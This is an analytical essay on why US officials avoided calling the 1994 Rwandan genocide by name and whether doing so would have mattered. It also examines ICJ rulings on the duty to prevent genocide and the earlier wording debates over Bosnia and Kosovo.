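In 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, gave its first full ruling on the duty to prevent genocide, in a case Bosnia brought against Serbia. The Court held that the Bosnian Serb army committed genocide when it killed thousands of Muslim men and boys after capturing the town of Srebrenica in July 1995. It did not attribute the massacre to Serbia or find Serbia complicit, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and for not cooperating with the UN tribunal that was trying the perpetrators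 (Akin, *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026).

The reasoning on prevention runs as follows.

1. Article I creates a duty of its own. In words that Buchwald and Keith quote, it "is not to be read merely as an introduction" to the later articles. The duty does not stop at a state's borders.
2. The duty is to try, not to succeed. Buchwald (2021), in *Ending Genocide*, testimony to a US government commission, quotes the Court's standard, which is that states must use "all means reasonably available to them". A state that did nothing cannot excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have worked.
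3. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. Distance matters, and so do political and other links. The state must also stay within international law. Buchwald and Keith understand the judgment to give no right to intervene militarily, let alone a duty.
4. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. If it has means likely to deter the suspected perpetrators, it must then make such use of them as circumstances permit.
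5. The state is liable only if genocide then takes place.

The last two steps are consistent under the general rule of state responsibility that the Court was applying. Under that rule, a state that must prevent an event breaches its obligation only if the event happens, although the duty begins when the state learns of a serious risk. If a government learns of the risk in March and does nothing, and a massacre follows in July, it should have acted from March and becomes liable in July. If the danger passes by itself, the government is not liable. Because it cannot know in March which will happen, it has a legal reason to act either way.

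The Court found that Serbia's leaders failed this test because they could hardly have been unaware of a serious risk of genocide, had great influence over the Bosnian Serbs, and could not show they had done anything to prevent it. It reached this conclusion without finding that they had known for certain that genocide was coming. The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for the failure to prevent, because nobody had proved that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre. It treated its declaration of Serbia's breach as a sufficient remedy.

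The judgment also distinguished complicity from failure to prevent genocide, which the human rights groups had combined in 1994. A state is complicit only if it actively helps the killers, but it can breach the duty to prevent by doing nothing. On this view, Kreczko was right to reject the accomplice argument, but rejecting it did not rule out a duty to prevent.

### Applying the ruling to Rwanda

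None of the Court's steps depends on anyone using the word "genocide". The duty depends on what a government knows or should know about the risk, and Buchwald and Keith note that it would ordinarily arise before anyone could determine that genocide had occurred. On this reading, avoiding the word until June 1994 did not postpone any obligation. If the United States had a duty, it began no later than 26 April, when the State Department's intelligence bureau put "genocide" in the title of a report. Any duty probably began earlier, since a UN investigator had raised the Convention in connection with attacks on Tutsi in August 1993.

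Under this rule, a government would gain little protection from liability by controlling what its spokesmen say. Its analysts' reports matter more because they are evidence of what it knew. Discouraging those reports would not remove the risk, because the test also covers what the government should normally have learned.

The extent of the duty is harder to determine. Washington had far less influence over Rwanda's leaders than Serbia had over the Bosnian Serbs. It had no troops in Rwanda and had closed its embassy, but State Department officials did contact Rwandan leaders regularly. In late April Prudence Bushnell, the department's second-ranking official for Africa, told Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, whom Ferroggiaro describes as the coordinator of the genocide, to stop the killings. He responded by calling for a ceasefire.

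American influence was much greater at the United Nations. On 15 April the State Department instructed its diplomats in New York to oppose any effort to keep UNAMIR in Rwanda. A court applying the 2007 test would probably pay most attention to that instruction, because the United States was using its influence to remove peacekeepers who were protecting some of the potential victims. It could easily have supported the peacekeepers, or at least not opposed them, without sending American soldiers.

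The lawyers of 1994 did not have the Court's judgment, and their advice was a defensible reading of a short and vague article. Kreczko's email also conflicts with the Court's later view less than it first appears to. He wrote that a finding of genocide did not create a duty, which is consistent with the Court's view that knowledge of the risk creates it. He also wrote that there was no duty to take "particular action", and the Court did not prescribe any. The conflict is over whether the United States already had a duty to do whatever it reasonably could, which his email did not address.

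### The American reading of Article I

American governments have not accepted the Court's interpretation. According to Buchwald and Keith, the United States holds that the duty to prevent and punish applies only within US territory and adds nothing to the specific obligations in the other articles. Those obligations are modest. Article V requires each party to pass laws against genocide, which Congress has done. Article VI provides for trial in the country where the crime took place or before an international tribunal. Article VII requires extradition, but only in line with a country's existing laws and treaties. A statement by the secretary of state that genocide had occurred in Rwanda would not have triggered any of these obligations.

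The structure of the Convention gives this reading some support. Article VIII says that a party "may" call on the UN to act, which would be odd to leave optional if Article I already obliged every party to use all reasonable means. But Article VI expressly refers to the territory where the crime was committed and Article I does not, which suggests that the drafters limited an obligation to a territory when they wanted to. The territorial reading also leaves prevention mainly to the state where the genocide is taking place, whose government is often responsible for it. The Court's reading seems better, though it does not list what officials must do.

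The American documents quoted in public are more guarded than the territorial position Buchwald and Keith describe. The later State Department memo denied a duty to take "particular measures" abroad, as Kreczko did, which leaves room for a duty to take some action of the government's own choosing. In 2005, before a UN summit on protecting populations from atrocities, the United States agreed that the international community had a responsibility to act in a "general and moral sense", but did not accept an "obligation to intervene under international law".

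Buchwald, a former State Department ambassador for global criminal justice, told the commission in 2021 that the disagreement may matter less than it seems. Even if the American view of the law is correct, he said, announcing that genocide has occurred can create "a tremendous sense of political and moral responsibility" to do what the Court considers legally required. He also opposed attaching automatic consequences to such announcements, because officials would then be under pressure to base the finding on whether they wanted those consequences, and advocates would press for it on the same basis. His warning applies to the kind of duty people imagined in 1994, which starts when somebody says the word, but much less to the Court's version, which binds a government even if it stays silent.

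### Myanmar and the cases since

The most recent ruling came on 19 November 2026, when the ICJ found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. It was the first time the court had held any state responsible for committing genocide. Myanmar's army had begun "clearance operations" against the Rohingya in August 2017, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia, a West African state with no direct connection to the events, sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention in 2019.

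The International Court of Justice enforced the duty to prevent genocide by placing Myanmar under a binding order almost seven years before it decided whether genocide had taken place. The Court's interim order, *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2020), records that The Gambia asked the judges to make Myanmar take "all measures within its power" to prevent genocidal acts. *ICJ*, from the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence of crimes there, confirms that the judges ordered this on 23 January 2020.

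In 2022 the Court confirmed that any party to the Convention may bring a case against another, even if it has not been harmed itself. 20minutos reported in *CIJ escuchará caso de atrocidades contra los rohinya* that the Court's president, Joan Donoghue, read out a summary of the decision. She had drafted the legal analysis on Rwanda in May 1994 as a State Department lawyer.

The 2026 judgment's treatment of the duty to prevent largely follows the ruling on Serbia. Akin's briefing describes an independent duty of due diligence that begins when a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk, and that depends on the state's capacity to influence the people involved. A state may not stand by until the genocide is complete. Myanmar breached the duty by failing to stop civilians who took part in the genocide alongside its security forces.

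The judges may also have loosened the rule that a state is liable only if genocide occurs. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the Court as recognising that a state may breach the duty when there is only a serious risk of genocide. This change would not have affected the outcome for Myanmar, because the Court found that genocide had taken place there.

Proof of intent was much more contentious than the duty to prevent. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) has 96 numbered paragraphs on genocidal intent and 18 on the duty to prevent. The EJIL: Talk! blog post *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) identifies proof of intent as the main disagreement behind the nine-to-six vote. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court required "fully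 conclusive" evidence that Myanmar had committed genocide. For the claim that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. Nine years after the events, with witnesses, satellite images and UN investigations before them, six of the fifteen judges were still not convinced of intent. If the duty to prevent genocide began only once everyone agreed on the word, it would begin too late for prevention.

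The judgment does not settle the American objection, however, because Myanmar failed to prevent crimes on its own territory by people its forces were working with. Article I covers that even if the duty to prevent genocide applies only within a state's own territory. Eleven other states joined the case to argue about what the Convention means, but the United States did not.

South Africa's case against Israel over Gaza may not settle the question either, because Israel is accused of committing the genocide as well as failing to prevent it. Israel denies the charge. The Court issued three interim orders in the first half of 2024 without deciding whether genocide was taking place, according to Polzin's *Did the ICJ Act Ultra Vires?* Israel's last written pleading is due in May 2029, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026),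 so a final judgment is years away.

Two other cases are closer to the American position in 1994 because they concern states accused of failing to prevent a genocide committed by others. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024 over its support for Israel, including arms supplies, and the following month the Court declined to order Germany to stop. In March 2025 Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates, accusing it of arming a militia that was committing genocide in Darfur. The Court dropped that case within two months without considering the duty to prevent, because the Emirates had joined the Convention with a reservation refusing the Court's jurisdiction. The United States made a similar reservation when it joined in 1988, so no other state could have sued it at the Court under the Convention over Rwanda without its consent, whatever Article I required.

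## Why officials avoided the word, and whether using it would have mattered

Critics of the Clinton administration usually claim both that officials put off saying "genocide" to avoid pressure to act and that more Rwandans died because of the delay. Good evidence supports the first claim, at least from late April onwards. The second is much harder to support, because the White House was trying to remove the UN peacekeepers before the first recorded discussion of the word.

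### Fear of pressure

The best evidence of motive dates from 1994. A State Department official wrote on 28 April that the label could raise expectations of action, and Kreczko predicted a month later that a finding of genocide would increase political pressure. Jehl, who revealed the press guidance on 10 June, wrote that the administration was trying to avoid "the rise of moral pressure to stop the mass killing". Buchwald and Keith also point to Christopher's willingness to say "acts of genocide". His department could see no meaningful difference between that phrase and "genocide", so doubt about the evidence cannot be the whole reason he avoided the plain word.

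*Bystanders to Genocide* (Power, 2001), an investigation for *The Atlantic* that drew on sixty interviews with American officials, describes a teleconference in late April as officials remembered it years later. Susan Rice, who worked on peacekeeping at the National Security Council, reportedly asked how using the word and then seeming to do nothing would affect the November congressional elections. Tony Marley, a military officer working with the State Department, remembered his colleagues' disbelief that anyone would say this aloud. Rice told Power that she did not recall the remark and that, if she had made it, it was "completely inappropriate, as well as irrelevant".

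The official who wrote the State Department memo expected the public to demand action. If Rice did ask the question, she assumed that the government would not act and was worried about the blame that would follow. Power found the same worry among other officials, who thought that naming the crime and then doing nothing would damage American credibility. This seems the more convincing motive, since nobody senior was considering sending troops.

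Officials faced very little pressure to act. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, said on 10 April that once the Americans were out, "that ought to be the end of it". A week later, the *Washington Post* wrote in an editorial that the United States had no national interest in taking a role. Representative Pat Schroeder said on 30 April that some groups were "terribly concerned about the gorillas" but that people did not know what could be done about the human victims. Power thinks the government was partly responsible for the public's silence, because voters seldom care about a distant crisis until their leaders tell them it matters, and leaders then cite the lack of interest as a reason to stay out. Officials may have prevented a public outcry, or they may have guarded against one that would not have happened anyway.

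### Law, the ceasefire, intent and Bosnia

Power also states as fact that officials believed the word would oblige the United States to act under the Genocide Convention. Her main document is the Pentagon paper of 1 May. Two former Security Council ambassadors gave this explanation some support at the 2014 conference in The Hague, whose transcript the US Holocaust Memorial Museum published. David Hannay, the British ambassador in 1994, said foreign ministry lawyers had told delegations not to use the word without a great deal of evidence, for fear of triggering the Convention. Karel Kovanda, the Czech ambassador, said a government that identifies genocide has to do something about it. Both spoke twenty years later and neither had worked for the United States, but their accounts make it more likely that some American officials shared the belief in April 1994.

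Another explanation is that officials who were trying to help wanted to stay neutral. After closing the embassy, the State Department pressed for a ceasefire between the army and the RPF and a return to the Arusha agreement. Prudence Bushnell telephoned commanders on both sides, and the National Security Archive (2015) has published her notebooks from those weeks and related cables. Colonel Bagosora told her that the RPF's offensive was provoking the massacres, so they could not end without a ceasefire first. Paul Kagame, the RPF's commander, doubted that a ceasefire would stop the killing. In 2014, Dallaire described the same deadlock, in which the RPF would not stop fighting until the massacres ended, and the government's forces said they could not end the massacres while they were fighting the RPF.

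If Washington had accused the government's side of genocide, it would have endorsed the RPF's side of that argument. A mediator might well want to avoid that, but the evidence that this motive affected the choice of words is indirect. Buchwald and Keith collected reasons for saying "acts of genocide" from released documents. The closest to this motive is a wish not to imply that the leaders of Bosnia or Rwanda were responsible.

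The ceasefire policy probably did more to shape what officials noticed. David Rawson, the American ambassador in Kigali until the evacuation, told Power that he and his colleagues had been looking for hopeful signs and "looking away from the dark signs". A diplomat who thinks of a crisis as a failing peace process will tend to see the dead as casualties of war. Hannay said in 2014 that he had grown uneasy about the Council's calls for a ceasefire, because one side was murdering civilians behind its own lines and a ceasefire would have legitimised that. Bushnell was harsher about her own work, and in a 2013 interview called the policy "keeping busy with tasks that lacked impact".

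Some officials said they had not known what was happening. Clinton told survivors at Kigali airport in 1998 that people like him, sitting in offices, "did not fully appreciate" the depth and speed of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman defended him in *Foreign Affairs* in 2000. He argued that the president could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about two weeks after it began. Joyce Leader, Rawson's deputy, told Power that by eight o'clock on the first morning she knew killers in Kigali were going from door to door for Tutsi, though Kuperman's argument was about the whole country.

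The National Security Archive's *1994 Rwanda Pullout Driven by Clinton White House, U.N. Equivocation* (2015) includes a 19 April email from Eric Schwartz of the NSC staff to Rice and Steinberg. Human Rights Watch had told him that peacekeepers were protecting thousands of Rwandans, perhaps 25,000, who would "quickly become victims of genocide" if the force left. "Is this true?" he asked. His uncertainty gives some support to Kuperman's dating of what officials knew, at least for the White House. But ignorance is a poor excuse after about 20 April, since officials had received the warning and only had to check it.

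Kovanda said in 2014 that genocide was so far outside a diplomat's normal experience that his colleagues on the Security Council did not understand what they were seeing in those early weeks. A friend of his, he said, called it a humanitarian catastrophe in good faith. This explanation seems right for the first half of April, but it does not fit Washington in May, when the State Department's intelligence bureau and lawyers had both concluded that the definition of genocide applied.

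Officials chose the phrase "acts of genocide" for Rwanda to be consistent with Bosnia, but that does not explain their reluctance to go further. The State Department had adopted the phrase for Bosnia because Christopher would not use "genocide" on its own there either. Calling Rwanda a genocide would also have raised the question of why Bosnia was not one, and Christopher eventually conceded at the same time that both were.

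These explanations apply to different periods. Until about 20 April, officials avoided the word largely because they were confused about the killing and attached to the peace process. A mistaken belief in a legal duty may have contributed until mid-May. Only fear of pressure or blame explains why officials were still avoiding the word in June.

### The policy came before the argument about the word

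The White House was already working to end the UN mission by the 12 April meeting at which Scheffer remembered officials discussing "acts of genocide". On 9 April Richard Clarke, who ran peacekeeping policy at the NSC, wrote to colleagues that of the UN forces that were not working, "few could be as clearly not working" as UNAMIR. He proposed joining France to build support for ending it. Around 11 April Bushnell wrote in her notebook that the NSC had asked the State Department to draft a resolution withdrawing the force. Two days later, a memo to Christopher about ending the mission included the remark that "this is not just a Belgian idea".

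Power wrote her article before the government released Clarke's email, and in her account Christopher agreed to a Belgian request for political cover. The newer documents make the American role look larger. They also make the word "genocide" look less important, because Clarke argued that UNAMIR could no longer do its job, and he could argue this without denying that genocide was taking place.

Hannay told the 2014 conference that the reluctance to use the word had not "made any difference to what was actually done". He had an interest in thinking so, since British diplomats had been cautious about the word too. But the dates support him for April, and to some extent for May. On 17 May the United States voted for a new force of 5,500, its largest policy change during the genocide. Christopher did not allow officials to say even "acts of genocide" until four days later.

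People who wanted intervention nevertheless thought that using the word would help. Human Rights Watch called for its use on 19 April, when it estimated that 100,000 people had died. Colin Keating of New Zealand, who was president of the Security Council that month, said in 2014 that Kovanda's draft resolution on genocide had helped him change the story he gave journalists each day. He was trying to bypass the diplomats he was negotiating with and reach the American public. The word could also have drawn attention to the killing inside the US government, where it received little. Clinton never called his senior advisers together to discuss it, and their deputies discussed it for fifteen minutes on 29 April.

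Alison Des Forges had called for recognition of the genocide, but when she testified to the House subcommittee in early May, she described herself as a pragmatist and spent most of her time on practical steps to stop the slaughter. If the choice was "between saying the word or saving lives, I am for saving lives", she told the members. Officials who feared the word more than the action could have accepted her position and helped quietly. But the haggling over peacekeepers and equipment continued, which suggests that officials wanted to avoid the action itself.

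### After 10 June

When Christopher finally used the plain word in Istanbul, American and UN officials were in the middle of an argument about vehicles. The new UN force was to consist largely of African soldiers, and the United States had promised them armoured support. Power gives this sequence:

- On 19 May the UN formally asked for fifty armoured personnel carriers.
- On 31 May the United States agreed to send them from Germany to Entebbe in Uganda.
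- Pentagon and UN planners then argued about who would pay, whether the UN would buy or lease the vehicles, and whether they should have tracks or wheels. Pentagon rules prevented the army from preparing them before the contracts were signed. The Pentagon also demanded $15 million to cover the transport of equipment and spare parts.
- In mid-June the White House intervened, and on 19 June the vehicles began to move, without the radios and heavy machine guns that the troops would need if they came under fire.

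By the time the vehicles arrived, the RPF had ended the genocide. The White House intervened within days of Christopher's remark and the front-page stories about the press guidance, so the publicity may have helped a little, though Power does not make that connection. The disputes were about money and contracts, and officials could have settled them in May, whatever they called the killing.

In his testimony of 30 June, Christopher maintained that the United States was meeting its obligations to prevent and punish genocide. Buchwald and Keith note that he cited progress on the tribunal for Yugoslavia. That tribunal was set up to punish crimes in a different genocide. In July the Security Council moved towards a tribunal for Rwanda, to which the United States later supplied evidence. Prosecution was easier to support than intervention because it did not require sending soldiers during the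 killing.

The US government moved much faster that summer to help Hutu refugees, whom nobody was calling victims of genocide. Huge numbers of them, including many of the killers, had fled to Zaire and Tanzania after the RPF's victory. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, took charge of an international relief effort, and his colleagues remembered him saying, "The President wants to do this, and we don't care what it takes." The comparison is imperfect because relief was safer than confronting the militias, but it suggests that what had been missing in April and May was the president's interest.

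John Shattuck told a similar story in 2014 about Haiti. He recalled describing the violence there to Clinton in September 1994, with photographs of people whom paramilitaries had attacked with machetes. "That looks like Rwanda," Clinton said, and he went on to authorise a force. Haiti mattered far more in American politics than Rwanda did, and Shattuck was remembering a conversation from twenty years earlier. If he remembered it correctly, Clinton responded to the violence in Haiti because it resembled Rwanda, without any finding that it was genocide.

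The weeks after 10 June are a poor test of what the word could have done in April. Most of the Tutsi victims were already dead by 17 May, according to Power, and the RPF was winning the war. Television viewers had also seen bodies clogging the Kagera River, and anyone unmoved by those pictures was unlikely to change their mind because Christopher used the word.

### How many lives an intervention could have saved

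Estimates of how many lives intervention could have saved usually start with Kuperman's article. He argued that by the time a large American force could have reached Rwanda, it would not have saved "even half of the ultimate victims". According to Power's summary, he thought a late intervention would have saved between 75,000 and 125,000 people. That is 15 to 25 per cent of Human Rights Watch's figure of 507,000 Tutsi dead.

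The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions that the president could not have acted on knowledge of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April, and that rescue had to come from a large American force, which takes time to transport. The killers worked so quickly that each week of delay added by either assumption greatly reduces the number of people who could have been saved.

Power disputes the starting date, arguing that mid-level officials knew the killers' intentions within a week of the crash and that their superiors could have known too. She also calls Kuperman's claims about what force could achieve "purely speculative", because nobody can say how the killers would have reacted to an announcement that American troops were coming. Dallaire's assistant, Brent Beardsley, told her that government forces "tended to back off" when they met determined resistance at close quarters. An announcement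 could equally have made the organisers hurry to finish before the troops arrived. Finally, Power argues that saving 75,000 people would have been worth doing.

Dallaire objects to the assumption about troops. On 9 April just over a thousand French, Belgian and Italian soldiers landed at Kigali to evacuate foreigners, while 300 US Marines stood by in Burundi. Together with his own force of about 2,500 and 800 Belgian reserves in Nairobi, they would have brought him close to the 5,000 he later asked for. "Suddenly there in Kigali we had the forces we needed to contain it," he told Power, "and maybe even to stop it." The usable force would have been smaller, since more than 900 of his own soldiers were Bangladeshis, and he said in 2014 that their army had ordered them to do nothing. But it would still have been in place eleven days before Kuperman's timeline begins.

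The RPF was an obstacle to any plan that began later. It opposed a foreign force in statements on 30 April and 12 May, and Dallaire said in 2014 that Kagame had not wanted him reinforced because the RPF was winning. Hannay did not think this opposition had influenced the Council, but it would certainly have mattered to soldiers landing in the middle of the RPF's offensive.

None of these figures measures how many lives were lost because officials avoided the word. Kuperman's range describes the effect of sending troops at about the time Human Rights Watch first called for the term. To estimate the effect of the word, one would also have to know how much more likely Clinton would have been to send troops if officials had used it. A ten-percentage-point increase in that chance would have saved an expected 7,500 to 12,500 lives, and a one-point increase around a thousand. Both increases are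 invented, and nobody has a good way of choosing between them, though the lower is easier to believe because Somalia was so recent and Congress was opposed. Dallaire's larger opportunity on 9 April came too early for the word to have made much difference, since the evacuation was over within days.

Using the word might have had more effect on measures that did not require American troops. Bushnell and others wanted to silence the radio station that was inciting the killers. On 5 May Frank Wisner of the Pentagon rejected jamming as "ineffective and expensive", quoting about $8,500 an hour for the aircraft. State Department lawyers also opposed it, citing broadcasting agreements and the American commitment to free speech. After a finding of genocide, supporters of jamming could have answered the lawyers by pointing out that the Convention also covers incitement. Wisner's practical objections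 would have remained, and he told Power that getting the aircraft into position would have taken weeks.

Threats by telephone required even fewer resources. When the owner of a Kigali hotel reported in May that an attack was coming, Bushnell planned to warn the Rwandan military that Washington would hold them personally responsible. A Pentagon officer recorded the plan with a mocking exclamation mark. The people inside the hotel survived. The owner later said that calls from Washington had helped dissuade the killers, but ten peacekeepers and four UN observers had also helped protect the people there.

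The strongest evidence that American policy led to deaths concerns the peacekeepers. About 25,000 Rwandans gathered at places where UNAMIR had people, and the killers were generally reluctant to massacre large groups in front of foreigners, even unarmed ones. Keating, who negotiated the cut to 270, said in 2014 that this was the only number the American delegation would accept. Hannay disagreed and blamed the Belgian and Bangladeshi withdrawals, but Ghana still had about 800 soldiers in Rwanda who were willing to stay. The Council voted for the cut on 21 April, a week before the State Department memo on whether the killing was genocide.

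## Bosnia in 1993 and Kosovo in 1999

When the killing began in Rwanda, American officials had been arguing about the word "genocide" for more than a year and a half because of the war in Bosnia. Bosnia had broken away from Yugoslavia in 1992, and Serb forces supported by Serbia were driving Muslims and other non-Serbs out of the territory they wanted. During that argument, the State Department settled on the phrase "acts of genocide". In 1999, during the war in Kosovo, officials used "indicators of genocide" instead.

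### The camps and the first resignation

In early August 1992 the journalist Roy Gutman reported in *Newsday* that Serbs had executed or starved more than 1,000 civilians in two camps. Within days, television viewers saw emaciated prisoners behind barbed wire. President George H. W. Bush recalled the Nazi camps but wanted to stay out of the war, which his secretary of state thought was Europe's problem. George Kenney, an officer on the State Department's Yugoslavia desk, resigned that month. As Buchwald and Keith report, he told the *Washington Post* that mid-level officials often cut or softened accounts of the suffering to reduce the pressure for American intervention.

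Officials found it much easier to say "crimes against humanity". In December Lawrence Eagleburger, by then secretary of state, told a conference in Geneva that such crimes had occurred in Bosnia. He named three men who bore political and command responsibility: Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia; Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader; and Ratko Mladić, Karadžić's military commander. Eagleburger apparently decided to do this on his way to the conference, after talking to Elie Wiesel. A lawyer involved told Buchwald and Keith that the conclusion "just seemed obvious".

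But Eagleburger would not say "genocide". Officials had sent him a memo through the department's dissent channel arguing that the Serbs were committing it. He found the memo persuasive but said he wanted to leave the judgement to the incoming Clinton administration. He was evidently willing to accuse foreign leaders, so his caution could have come from the difficulty of proving intent or from the action people would expect to follow a finding of genocide.

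### Where "acts of genocide" came from

*The Pin-Stripe Approach to Genocide* (Johnson, 1994) lists many of the official statements on Bosnia. Johnson was a State Department officer who opposed the policy. Frank McCloskey, a Democratic congressman from Indiana, had the essay printed in the *Congressional Record*. The table combines Johnson's list with statements that Buchwald and Keith quote.

| Date | Speaker | Wording on Bosnia |
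|---|---|---|
| 7 August 1992 | President Bush | Could not yet confirm "a genocidal process" |
| January 1993 | Patricia Diaz Dennis, assistant secretary for human rights | "It borders on genocide" |
| January 1993 | Christopher, at his confirmation hearing | "near-genocidal conditions, or perhaps genocidal conditions" |
| 23 March 1993 | Written answer to Senator Dole | "acts tantamount to genocide" |
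| 18 May 1993 | Christopher, to a House committee | Some acts "could constitute genocide" if their purpose was to destroy a group |
| 10 June 1993 | Tim Wirth, State Department counselor | "genocidal acts have taken place" |
| 18 November 1993 | Written answer in Wirth's name | Certain acts "constitute acts of genocide" |
| 30 June 1994 | Christopher, to a Senate committee | Genocide, without qualification |

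Much of the movement in 1993 was a response to McCloskey. On 1 April he asked Christopher for a yes-or-no answer on whether the Serb campaign was genocide. Christopher called this a legal question and promised to get back to him. The next day Marshall Harris, the Bosnia desk officer, drafted a statement saying that ethnic cleansing "includes actions that meet the international definition of genocide". All the relevant bureaus approved it, but the department never issued it. Harris believed that the incoming spokesman, Tom Donilon, had stopped it after consulting Christopher. In September the bureaus approved similar wording, but Christopher's senior staff rejected it.

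Buchwald and Keith could not establish exactly how "acts of genocide" became the preferred phrase, but they found one recollection. Jim Hooper, a former official, told them that he and a colleague met Christopher in the spring of 1993 to discuss a new dissent memo and asked him whether the atrocities were genocide. Christopher turned to Samuel Lewis, the head of policy planning, who hesitated and then said that they were probably "acts of genocide". Christopher seemed to embrace the distinction. If Hooper remembered this correctly, Lewis improvised the answer, though he may have heard the phrase elsewhere. In April 1993 the International Court of Justice had ordered Yugoslavia to ensure that certain armed units did not commit "any acts of genocide".

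The phrase did not become official for several more months. The bureaus sent Christopher a memo dated 1 October, and according to Johnson he approved the wording on the 13th. McCloskey then wrote a *New York Times* article calling on Christopher to resign and criticizing his refusal to use the word "genocide". Christopher withdrew his approval, a decision McCloskey later called "an unconscionable act of pique". The department sent Congress the wording in November, in reply to a question McCloskey had asked Wirth in June. The phrase had therefore been official for only about six months when officials writing the May 1994 memo on Rwanda appealed to consistency with Bosnia.

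The sentence that Christopher's staff rejected in April means almost the same thing as the one he approved in October. Lawyers in the department told Johnson that even "tantamount to genocide" was legally no different from "genocide".

### What senior officials feared

On the day of McCloskey's first question, President Clinton told newspaper editors that the United States must not use "words that will outstrip our capacity to back them up". He was discussing Bosnia in general, not the word "genocide", but a State Department official raised the same worry in writing about Rwanda a year later.

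Some of Christopher's own diplomats wanted more action to go with the words. In April 1993, twelve who worked on Bosnia sent him a letter calling the war a Serb genocide. The Los Angeles Times' *State Dept. Aides Urge Use of Military Force in Bosnia* quoted an internal memo from that month, possibly the same letter, that described the policy's result as "Western capitulation to Serbian aggression".

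Johnson attended a lunch on 28 April at which Wiesel argued that the camps and mass murders required outside intervention, whether or not they amounted to genocide. Peter Tarnoff, an under secretary, accepted the point but said that failure in Bosnia would destroy the Clinton presidency. Wirth said that an even higher moral stake was "the survival of the fragile liberal coalition" that the presidency represented. Tarnoff and Wirth resisted even though Wiesel had deliberately set the word aside. They were worried about getting into the war, and would probably have been just as worried without the Genocide Convention.

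Christopher gave his most evasive testimony on 18 May, when he called the definition of genocide "fairly technical" and stressed that all sides had committed atrocities. He added that he had never heard of genocide by Jews against Germans. An official told Johnson that late the previous day the secretary's office had urgently asked for information only on atrocities by Bosnian Muslims. After the testimony, the acting head of the human rights bureau sent Christopher a memo reminding him that Serb forces were responsible for the vast majority of the war crimes.

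On 21 July, according to Time, Christopher said that the United States was doing "all it can consistent with our national interest". In an oral history at the Library of Congress, an officer who had worked on Bosnia called hearing the secretary say this "a new low point". Harris and two other officers, Steve Walker and Jon Western, resigned in August. All three called the war genocide. McCloskey, who had charged that the government was ignoring genocide, raised the subject again at a hearing in November, and Christopher replied that the congressman's aims would require several hundred thousand American ground troops.

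### Whether the evidence justified the caution

Johnson considered whether officials hedged because they needed more evidence or because they feared pressure to act. He interviewed sixteen current and former State Department employees and concluded that they feared pressure. His best argument is that the officials who said they needed more evidence made little effort to get it. The department assigned an officer with no previous knowledge of the Balkans and an intern just out of college to compile war crimes reports for the UN.

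Johnson was a committed critic, and his account of the rejected drafts relied mainly on Harris, who had gone to work for McCloskey. Buchwald and Keith describe somewhat more effort. Eagleburger asked the intelligence agencies in late 1992 to collect information on genocide, and Western later wrote that the agencies had helped send the UN "extensive evidence" of atrocities by July 1993. But Buchwald and Keith found few signs that senior officials were interested in the results.

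However, there was real doubt about whether Serb forces meant to destroy the Bosnian Muslims or to drive them out and take their land. Mladić had warned the Bosnian Serb parliament in May 1992 that removing everyone who was not a Serb "would be genocide", but expelling people does not by itself show an intent to destroy them as a group. Early in 1994 Peter Galbraith, the ambassador to Croatia, cabled that the war met the criteria for genocide. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday this is a must read cable* (2009), his evidence included the shelling of Sarajevo and the harassment of minorities "in an attempt to force them to leave". Such harassment is better described as ethnic cleansing.

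"Acts of genocide" was therefore more defensible in Bosnia than in Rwanda, where the killers had hunted down men, women and children. An official could honestly believe that some Serb commanders wanted to destroy the Muslims in their area while the leadership mainly wanted territory. But this does not explain why Christopher's staff rejected Harris's draft, which made the same limited claim.

The courts later applied the term even more narrowly. The UN tribunal for Yugoslavia convicted several people of genocide for the Srebrenica massacre, which killed about 8,000. When Buchwald and Keith published their study in March 2019, the tribunal had convicted nobody of genocide for the atrocities of 1992 to 1994, the ones officials had been arguing about, although some rulings were still under appeal. The International Court of Justice reached similar conclusions in its 2007 judgment. It would find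 genocide only if the facts allowed no inference other than an intent to destroy the group.

These rulings do not support Christopher's formula, since prosecutors had proved neither "genocide" nor "acts of genocide" for the period before Srebrenica. But a government does not have to meet a court's standard of proof before calling a crime genocide. As Buchwald and Keith point out, even a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court can bring a charge of genocide on "substantial grounds", and a government trying to prevent the crime has to speak much earlier than a court would.

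Christopher's use of the word "genocide" in June 1994 also suggests that officials had overestimated its effect. NATO did not begin its sustained bombing of Bosnian Serb forces until more than a year later, after the Srebrenica massacre.

### "Indicators of genocide" in Kosovo

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with an ethnic Albanian majority. In 1998 tension between the Albanians and the Serbian authorities turned into open conflict, which displaced more than 230,000 people, according to one report. NATO began bombing Serbian forces on 24 March 1999 after peace talks failed. The Serbs responded by expelling Albanians on a much larger scale. On 28 March the German defence minister said that "genocide has begun", and the next day a reporter asked the White House spokesman whether the United States was using the word.

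David Scheffer, who had taken part in the 1994 discussions about Rwanda, was now the State Department's ambassador for war crimes issues. On 1 April he went to the Macedonian border and interviewed refugees, who described killings, beatings and forced marches. A cable on the visit, released by the Clinton Library (2026), called these "crimes against humanity". The State Department (1999) then published an account of his interviews, in which it said that the refugees' reports and other information "clearly demonstrate" ethnic cleansing, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Department also said that the widespread and systematic character of the Serbs' conduct was among the "indicators of genocide".

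The Associated Press reported the phrase on 7 April, two weeks after the bombing began, in Briscoe's *U.S. Warns of Serb Prosecutions*. Scheffer repeated it at a press briefing on 9 April. Officials had taken more than a year to settle on "acts of genocide" for Bosnia.

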